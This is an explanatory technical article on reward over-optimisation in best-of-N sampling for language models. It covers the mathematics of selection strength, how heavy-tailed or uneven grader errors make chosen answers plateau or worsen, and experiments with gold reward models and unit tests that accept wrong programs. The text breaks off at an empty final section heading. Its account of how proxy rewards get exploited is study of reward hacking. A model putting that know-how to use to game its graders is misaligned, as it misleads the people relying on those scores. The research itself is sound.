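# Reward over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling, and what iterative feedback changes

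## How best-of-N sampling works and why its gains level off

Best-of-N sampling is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a grading program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Some papers call this rejection sampling or reranking. The method is easy to build and usually works, but it takes roughly N times as much compute per prompt. Its main weakness is that the score is only a proxy for the quality the user wants. As N grows, the highest score keeps rising, but the quality of the chosen answer can rise, level off or fall.

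### One request, many drafts

Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, and N is 16.

1. The tenant types the request once. It goes to the *base model*, which the selection leaves unchanged.
2. The base model writes 16 letters, each from scratch. They differ because the model draws each word at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the likeliest word; at temperature zero all 16 letters would be practically identical.
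3. A grader gives every letter a number, the *proxy reward*.
4. The program returns the letter with the highest number and throws away the other 15.

The tenant wants the boiler fixed, or at least a letter that a sensible friend would approve of. That is the *true reward*, and none of the four steps measures it. If the grader scores long letters slightly too high, it will probably still pick a decent letter out of 16, but out of 16,000 it may well pick the longest one that is not obviously bad.

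### Where the scores come from

For open-ended writing, the usual grader is a reward model trained on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to assign scores that predict their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the common statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

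Human labellers disagree with one another, and the reward model learns biases that they don't share. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that two of their labellers agreed on the better summary 72% of the time. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version in about three-quarters of cases, but the larger reward model scored it higher in only about two-thirds, which suggests that a reward model can favour longer text more than people do.

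Other graders need no preference data. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the answer and grading instructions. For code, developers can run unit tests. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab sampled ten candidate edits for each software issue, kept the three that passed the most tests, and ran a further selection step on those. A model also wrote the tests, so their results were as much a proxy as a learned score is. Papers on mathematics and code usually call the grader a *verifier*, whether it is a program or a model.

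The oldest kind of score measures similarity to a reference answer. ROUGE, long the standard metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It is a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their labellers in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their base models, compared with 50% by chance. When they used ROUGE to choose among as many as 2,048 summaries, human approval of the chosen summary peaked with fewer summaries to choose from, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model.

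### From summaries to coding agents

The method's current use began with the same 2020 OpenAI paper. The paper's main subject was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward. An appendix presented best-of-N as a simple alternative, which samples N summaries at temperature 0.7, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Labellers judged the two methods' outputs about equally good when their average rewards were equal.

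A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made best-of-N sampling the main method in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. Their best system drew 64 answers from the largest model and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, and to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the unselected model's only 58% of the time. They suggest one reason is that 64 attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model ranks the answers after that information has been gathered. In the same year *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) applied best-of-N sampling to school mathematics, normally with 100 sampled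 solutions per problem.

The method is still widely used. In question answering, *HSRM* (2026) trains a small verifier to choose among eight solutions to a maths problem. In post-training, the selected answers become training examples, so that the model learns to produce in one attempt what used to take N. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) does it for product recommendation. It samples several chains of reasoning, measures how much each one helps a fixed model predict the right item, and keeps the best one if it helps. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to report on the weather, keeps up to two attempts per question from those that fully pass its verifier. Training on selected answers also builds the grader's errors into the model's weights, which selection alone does not do.

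For agents, each sample is a whole working session in which the model reads files, edits code and runs commands. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that a verifier choosing among finished sessions cannot guide any step along the way. Such selection can still improve results. In All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, a coding agent solved 60.6% of a benchmark's software issues with one session each. Running five sessions per issue, filtering them with tests and using a learned critic to pick one raised that to 66.4%. The grader can also be a person, as in Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), which advises users of OpenAI's Codex to request three attempts at a difficult code restructuring, read all three and apply the cleanest.

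### How hard the selection pushes

Every letter that the base model might write can be placed on a line in order of score, with each letter taking up as much of the line as its probability. Let u be a position on that line, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single randomly sampled letter is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The best of N letters falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's position, N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1 for large N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64 about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a defect confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while hardly changing any benchmark average.

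KL divergence also expresses the strength of selection, by measuring how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection has multiplied each answer's probability. At position u this factor is N·u^(N−1), and its logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log u. Since log u averages −1/N over the chosen answers, the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N nats, or about 3.2 nats at N = 64.

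Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This condition plausibly holds for boiler letters, but it fails for yes-or-no questions.

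The table puts both measures beside the payoff in the most favourable case, a perfect grader and answers whose quality follows a bell curve.

| N | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Average quality of the winner (standard deviations above the base model's mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 2.3 |
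| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 2.8 |

The divergence grows slowly with N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached only about 10 nats at N = 60,000. The divergence also doesn't measure whether the answers improved. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner outscores a fresh answer from the base model with probability at most N/(N+1), which is 98% at N = 64. The actual probability should be close to this bound for long answers that seldom tie. Yet the people who judged WebGPT preferred the winner only 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from ordinary disagreement between people, and the rest comes from the difference between the proxy reward and the true one.

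### Three reasons for a plateau

A plateau is the range of N in which drawing more samples no longer improves the chosen answer. It has three possible causes, and only one is a flaw in the grader.

**The best of many draws improves slowly.** The last column of the table assumes a perfect grader, and its gains still level off. Going from 1 letter to 4 raises quality by a full standard deviation, while going from 64 to 256 takes 192 more letters and raises it by only half a standard deviation. When quality follows a bell curve, the gain grows only with the square root of log N. When answers are simply right or wrong, the success rate approaches 100%. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 8 attempts contain a correct solution in 94% of cases and 16 attempts in 99.7%, which leaves little to gain from more attempts. Nakano and colleagues concluded that a fixed computing budget is best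 spent on a moderate amount of selection. Their efficient combinations ranged from 4 answers with a 760-million-parameter model to 64 answers with a 175-billion-parameter model.

**The base model produces nothing better.** If all 16 answers are nearly identical, choosing among them is little better than taking the first. Low temperature makes answers more alike, and training can too. Nakano and colleagues found that best-of-N selection on top of reinforcement learning was hardly better than best-of-N selection alone, and one reason they suggest is that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied. Even when the answers vary, the correct one may be too rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 64 will include a solution less than 1% of the time, so the grader will almost never have a correct answer to choose.

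The standard way to check whether sampling produces correct answers is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Snorkel AI (2026), for example, reports pass@1 and pass@3 for coding agents. A perfect grader choosing among k attempts would score pass@k, so once pass@k stops rising, better grading can at most raise the actual score to that level.

**The score no longer separates good from bad among the top scorers.** When this happens, pass@k keeps rising but the chosen answer does not improve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include a correct answer in 96% of cases, but a grader that picks at random will be right 5% of the time at any N. Real graders fall somewhere between those two figures. At large N, their accuracy depends on how well they can tell the highest-scoring answers apart, because those are the ones they are choosing among.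 A grader may reliably mark down a rude or rambling boiler letter but be unable to rank the best fifty usefully.

Gui and colleagues describe a case where this happens even though the errors are mild and unrelated to quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error, quality has an upper limit, and each additional point of error is less likely by the same factor (a Laplace distribution). Above the score that a flawless answer would get without error, any further increase comes only from error and gives no more information about quality. The quality of the chosen answer then levels off above the base model's average and below its best.

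Experiments can isolate this cause by improving only the grader. *HSRM* kept the same small generator and eight draws per problem, but increased the number of problems used to train the verifier from 25 to 500. The chance that the verifier scored a correct solution above a wrong one to the same problem rose from 61% to 72%, and the accuracy of the chosen answers on a set of school maths problems rose from 83.4% to 86.2%. The extra correct answers came from choosing better among the samples, and drawing more samples would have been a poor substitute.

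### When quality falls

True reward falls, rather than levelling off, only when the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, so that stronger selection picks worse answers. The general adage is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Gao and colleagues, who measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human judges, call it *over-optimisation*. The term also covers the milder case in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls.

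In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* found that accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to 400 per problem and then began to drop. The paper attributes the drop to solutions that fool the verifier, which is plausible because even rare errors are likely to appear in a large enough sample. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, best-of-N will select a wrong solution whenever such a solution is sampled. That happens about 10% of the time with 100 samples, about a third of the time with 400, and almost always with 3,200.

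## When more samples help, stall or harm: the mathematics

Whether more samples help depends on how good the highest-scoring answers really are. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u, where ranks run from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For any useful grader, Q rises over most of its range. When N is large, the selected answers have ranks near 1, so whether quality keeps rising with N depends on the shape of Q there.

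### Quality as an average over ranks

The winner of N draws sits at rank u with density N·u^(N−1). Its expected true reward, V(N), is therefore the average of Q with that density as the weight:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

At N = 1, every u has equal weight, so V(1) is the average quality of a random draw. Increasing N only moves weight towards u = 1.

Gui and colleagues use the formula to work out what one more draw is worth. A new draw matters only if it outscores the current winner. For the winner's rank to jump across a given level u, the first N draws must all lie below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one must lie above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q over all the levels that the winner might cross gives

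V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N·(1−u)·Q′(u) du

where Q′ is the slope of Q. The weight u^N·(1−u) is never negative. If Q never slopes downward, no extra draw can lower the expected quality, so V can turn down only if Q does. The reverse doesn't hold, because a dip in the middle of Q may be too slight to show up in V. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the value of a 65th draw depends mostly on the slope of Q near rank 0.985.

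### A defect in the top 1%

Suppose a grader orders letters to a landlord perfectly, with one exception. The top 1% of scores go to letters so full of legal threats that the landlord stops replying. Then Q(u) = u up to rank 0.99 and Q(u) = 0 above it. The integral runs only up to 0.99, and

V(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1)

| N | Chance that the winner is a worthless letter | Average quality of the winner | The same without the defect |
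|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Expected quality is highest at N = 9 and N = 10, where it is exactly equal. The tenth draw has a 1% chance of being a worthless letter, which would displace a winner worth 0.81 on average, so the expected loss is 0.0081. The expected gain from drawing a better honest letter is also 0.0081. Beyond N = 10, the gain from each new draw shrinks roughly as 1/N², while the risk stays at 1%. From N = 69 onward, the chosen letter is worse on average than a random one.

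This grader orders 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. A test of best-of-N can also miss such a defect if N is small. If the worthless letters had filled only the top 0.01% of scores, they would have changed V(64) by less than 0.01, and the collapse would have come at an N in the thousands. Gui and colleagues prove that, in general, however well a curve behaves up to the largest N measured, a defect further up the ranking could still make it fall at a larger N.

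The identity also holds for an average over many prompts if Q is averaged the same way. The average curve can be more complicated than the curve for any single prompt. For example, if easy prompts peak at a small N and hard ones at a large N, average quality may rise and fall more than once.

### When the error has nothing to do with quality

The simplest model of an imperfect grader is score = true reward + error, where the error is independent of the true reward, which has an upper limit. Gui and colleagues show that, under this model, the right end of Q depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

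Take answers that are either right (true reward 1) or wrong (true reward 0), with half of each. An answer with score s is either a right answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is right equal the probability density of an error of s − 1 divided by that of an error of s. Three error distributions give three different results:

- For a Gaussian error (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, the odds are e^(s−1/2), which grow without limit.
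- For a Laplace error with scale 1, whose density falls by the same factor with each extra point, the odds are e, or about 2.7, at every score above 1.
- For a heavy-tailed error whose density falls as 1/t⁴ for a large error t, the odds are (s/(s−1))⁴, which shrink towards 1.

| Error | Chance that the answer is right at score 3 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | 99.99% | practically 100% |
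| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed | 84% | 60% | 51% |

With Gaussian error, a wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a right answer does to reach the same score, and that extra point becomes less likely as scores rise. Quality therefore keeps rising towards the best possible value as N grows, but slowly. In the right-or-wrong case, the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any negative power of N.

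With Laplace error, the extra point is equally unlikely however high the scores go, so quality levels off, at 73% in this example. It does so quickly, and further draws don't improve it. Only a better grader raises the plateau. Halving the scale of the error would lift it to 88%.

When errors are heavy-tailed, the extra point makes little difference at extreme scores. A score of 100 almost certainly reflects a huge error, which a wrong answer is about as likely to receive as a right one. As N grows, the average quality of the winner therefore returns to that of a random draw. If selection helped at some smaller N, there must be a best N, and more draws eventually do harm. Gui and colleagues calculate the best N for Student-t errors, a family of bell-shaped distributions whose tails get heavier as a parameter ν gets smaller. When half of the answers are right, the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11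 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these figures and mainly lowered the winner's average quality at the best N.

A high correlation between score and true reward does not prevent true reward from falling as N grows. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with Student-t errors, true reward had begun to fall by N = 512 when ν was 6 or less, even at a correlation of 0.95, though the fall came later and was smaller than at lower correlations. With ν = 30, true reward was still rising at N = 512. The theory predicts that it would eventually fall in this case too, but at an N far beyond the simulated range.

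If the logarithm of the error density never bends upward, as with Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q cannot fall, whatever mixture of good and bad answers the base model writes. If it bends upward anywhere, some mixture makes Q fall. This complicates certifying a grader, because even when nearly all errors are Gaussian, a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to make quality return to the average as N grows. Such errors might come from a rare formatting quirk that distorts the score, and the few answers that have them will dominate the extreme scores. Halving the share of these answers only doubles the N up to which the problem is sure not to appear.

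### When bad answers have the largest errors

So far we have assumed that the grader's error is equally large for every answer. Real graders may be less consistent on bad answers than on good ones. For example, good letters to a landlord resemble one another, while bad ones can go wrong in ways that the grader's training data never covered.

Suppose half of the answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a Gaussian distribution. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 1 is about three times as likely to be right as wrong, and one that scores 2 is twice as likely. But an answer that scores 3 is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as right, because 3 is three standard deviations above the mean for wrong answers and four above the mean for right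 ones. Above 3, the odds that an answer is wrong keep rising, because wrong answers' scores are more widely spread.

Gui and colleagues prove that this holds generally for Gaussian errors whose size depends on the true reward. As N grows, the winner's true reward tends to whichever level has the largest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random, and if the worst answers have the largest errors, it eventually returns them. In one simulation where the winner's true reward fell, the grader still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence of quality unless good and bad answers have errors of the same kind and size. Which answer wins depends first on differences in how heavy the error tails are, then on differences in spread, and only then on the difference in true reward.

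### The contest between right and wrong answers

For problems with definite answers, the same effect can also be understood by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-N succeeds when the right answer scores higher. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses how this comparison changes with N.

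The first extra draw depends on ordinary comparisons. Two draws contain one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1−p), where p is the share of right answers. The second draw therefore helps exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large N the outcome depends on the upper tails instead. Combining the two gives four patterns:

| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which side has the stronger upper tail? | Accuracy as N grows |
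|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises |
| No | Right answers | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls |

The third row is over-optimisation. With Gaussian scores it occurs when right answers have the higher mean (μc > μw) and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σw > σc). The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal, μc + σc·√(2 log n) = μw + σw·√(2 log n), and solving for n gives

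n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

Suppose the means differ by 1 and σc = 0.5. If σw = 0.75, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.0625) = 8 and n* is about 3,000. If σw = 1, the exponent is 2 and n* is about 7. Increasing the spread of wrong answers by a third cuts n* by a factor of about 400, so any estimate of n* from a few dozen scores will be unreliable.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, the rough point at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one. It is not the N with the highest accuracy. A direct calculation for the same two cases, with half of the answers right, shows that the two values of N can be far apart. With σw = 0.75, accuracy peaks at 87% around N = 25 and drops to about 72% by N = 3,000. With σw = 1, it peaks at 73% at N = 5 and is back to about 50%, the level of a random draw, by N = 64. The formula also leaves out p, although a base model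 that is rarely right produces fewer right answers to choose from. Yano and colleagues give a version that includes p, but it must be solved numerically.

An imperfect grader slows improvement even when the failure rate eventually approaches zero. If each sample is right with probability p, best-of-N with a perfect grader fails with probability (1−p)^N, which shrinks exponentially in N. When the grader's scores are Gaussian and more spread out among right answers than wrong ones, the failure rate shrinks only as a power of N. Estimates based on pass@k alone, which assumes a perfect grader, will therefore overstate how much extra sampling helps.

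### Verifiers that only pass or fail

Many verifiers accept or reject answers instead of scoring them. With a test suite, for example, the system returns one of the programs that the suite accepts. Suppose that 5% of the base model's answers are right, and that the verifier accepts all of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 draws, it accepts all 500 right answers and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. A randomly chosen accepted answer is therefore right with probability 500/975, or 51%.

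Extra draws make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make an accepted answer any more reliable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) puts this in a formula. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if s is the share of draws that the verifier accepts and a is the share that are both right and accepted, the success rate is

(a/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one draw passes. A run in which nothing passes counts as a failure. Here a = 0.05 and s = 0.0975, so the success rate is 5% at N = 1, 33% at N = 10 and 51% at N = 64, and it stays at 51% as N grows. Nearly every set of 64 draws contains a right answer, so the verifier causes the plateau.

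When right answers are rare, even a low rate of false acceptances greatly lowers the ceiling. Cutting the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 51% to 84%. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raises it only if voting lowers the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. Repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent. For example, a test suite that misses a bug once will miss it again when rerun.

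For a single problem, the formula's value never falls as N grows. A fall becomes possible when wrong answers are penalised and the problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems tend to produce an accepted right answer early, so the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly ones the model can hardly solve, and an answer that finally passes is likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as (1−α)ε / (α + (1−α)ε), where α is the share of answers that are right, all of which pass, and ε is the share of wrong answers that pass. With ε at 5%, this probability is 49% when one answer in 20 is right and 98% when one in 1,000 is.

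*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the rate of false positives on programming problems rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for Code Llama. If a wrong program does enough harm compared with the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts is small, and it can even be zero. A developer has reason to trust a program that took 500 attempts to pass less than one that passed first time.

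### Noise that disappoints without doing harm

Gao and colleagues derive a simpler formula for a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, the expected true reward at a given proxy score is

average true reward + (proxy score − average proxy score) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, the fraction is one half, and only half of any gain in the score is real. At N = 64, the winner's true reward would be about 1.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3 for a perfect grader. The user gets less than the score promises, but more selection still helps. This is the same rising case as Gui and colleagues' Gaussian one, except that a bell curve sets no upper limit on the true reward, so the gains never run out.

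The formula cannot produce a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues observed falls in their experiments, and they conclude that the noise must break the assumptions or that something else is going on. They mainly attribute the falls to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may have learned that length is good. That rule works until selection reaches answers so long that extra length no longer helps, and the relation between score and quality then changes. Independent noise of a fixed size cannot represent this change.

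### Catastrophic Goodhart

A more extreme failure is possible when errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a model can then receive an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the base model's. The paper mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers commonly penalise KL divergence from the base model, hoping that a model that stays close to it cannot exploit the reward very much.

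This hope fails when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such answers once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by more than 1 point, yet its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.013 nats. The other 999 answers are unchanged, so the average true reward hardly moves. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 1,000 that often would require a divergence of about 500 nats. With a heavy tail, a model can get the same gain with even less divergence by producing higher scores more rarely, and the divergence can be as close to zero as one likes.

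Best-of-N cannot do quite this, because it never multiplies an answer's probability by more than N. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives more weight to large increases in probability. They show that limiting Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise under heavy tails, where limiting KL divergence may not. For best-of-N, their bound on the expected top score grows as (log N)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies that growth term by 1.4 for a bell curve (θ = 2) and by 4 for θ = 0.5. The bound limits the proxy score but doesn't ensure that the true reward rises.

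Kwa and colleagues also prove a result for a setting closer to best-of-N, in which a system keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the threshold is then raised. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining answers returns to that of the base model. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. Gui and colleagues also find that heavy-tailed error returns the average to that of the base model when the true reward has an upper limit.

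### Which assumptions real reward models are likely to break

Heavy tails are probably not the main problem with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. However, 16,000 texts are too few to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million answers, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

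Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues think this is why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. The true reward can fall even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader scores answers correctly unless their true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, in which case it adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. Under strong selection, the winner's expected true reward returns to 0 because only these mediocre answers have errors large enough to reach the very highest scores.

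The assumption of equal spread is doubtful for the same reason. Yano and colleagues compared the scores of right and wrong answers on three combinations of dataset and base model. For five of six reward models, the wrong answers' scores had the larger variance in all three combinations. Under the Gaussian formula, accuracy should eventually fall in all those cases. But the formula can't reliably predict when, and score distributions that look Gaussian in the middle may not be Gaussian in the top thousandth, where the selected answers come from. On real candidate pools of limited size, Gui and colleagues found that falls in accuracy were uncommon and concentrated in code.

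## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Measuring how true reward changes with N requires the true reward of many thousands of candidate answers, and having people judge them all is too expensive. Researchers have therefore used settings where a larger second reward model, an answer key, or an error-free simulator can replace human judgement.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

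Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation in 2022. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true reward. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and this *gold reward model*, in place of human labellers, marked the answer it scored higher in each pair. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the gold model scored that answer.

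Averaged over many questions, the gold score first rose with N and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The trend was much less smooth on a single question. The table shows the answers selected by a proxy with 12 million parameters for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
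| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but by N = 100 the proxy's top choice has changed from the sponge to a tornado. The gold model is also wrong here, because it scores the pothole above the sponge. An experiment that treats a gold model's scores as the truth cannot detect that model's errors. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and warn that reward models' errors are substantially correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, for example, selecting for length raises both scores and the experiment records an improvement. The quality a person would perceive may therefore start to fall before the gold score does.

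### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the average gold score:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gold score of the chosen answer minus the base model's average. KL is the divergence of best-of-N from the base model, log N − (N−1)/N. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, R is back to zero and the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

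The fall is much slower in N than in d, because d grows only as the square root of log N. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which puts the peak at d = 2:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, using seven times the best N reduces the gain by 5%, and R would not return to zero until N reached about 24 million. Most of the gain is achieved by N = 16, so on a curve like this a developer loses little by stopping early.

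Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had results only up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores when they later ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. They found no equally good formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d but ended up higher than their fits predicted. The gold formula describes only the range they measured. If it is extended beyond that range, the true reward falls without limit as N grows, which is impossible if the reward has a minimum.

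### What moved the peak

With the base model and the data held fixed, larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The trend was regular enough to predict the best gold score attainable with a proxy of a given size.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked answers barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would resist optimisation equally well, whether that accuracy came from size or data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

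The size of the base model mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But for both models, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so they don't rule out a trend.

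They also optimised against the same kind of proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), and at much larger KL divergences. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results looked far more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise.

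### Noisy labels

The gold model in these experiments always labelled consistently, whereas human labellers often disagree. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, imitates this disagreement by using large language models as labellers and adding random noise to their preferences. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaFarm's best-of-N results got worse beyond N = 16 when the label noise was 25%, about the level of disagreement in real preference data.

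Label noise probably has much the same effect as a shortage of data. If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, each one carries about a fifth as much information as a reliable label. A developer who trains a reward model on ordinary human comparisons should therefore expect the true reward to peak earlier than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used clean labels.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

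For code, the true reward is whether the program works, and the proxy is often a set of unit tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* examines whether a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one passes the tests. If the tests accept some wrong programs, they limit the accuracy the weak model can reach this way, as would any pass-or-fail verifier that accepts wrong answers.

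In the experiments, weak models write fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their wrong ones pass the tests. The paper reports a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its rate of false positives. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the tests accept every right program and 20% of the wrong ones. However many attempts it makes, its accuracy cannot exceed 0.20/(0.20 + 0.16), or 56%, so it stays behind a strong model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt. If the tests accepted only 5% of the wrong programs, the limit would be 83% and the weak model could overtake the strong one.

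### Pools of answers with known correctness

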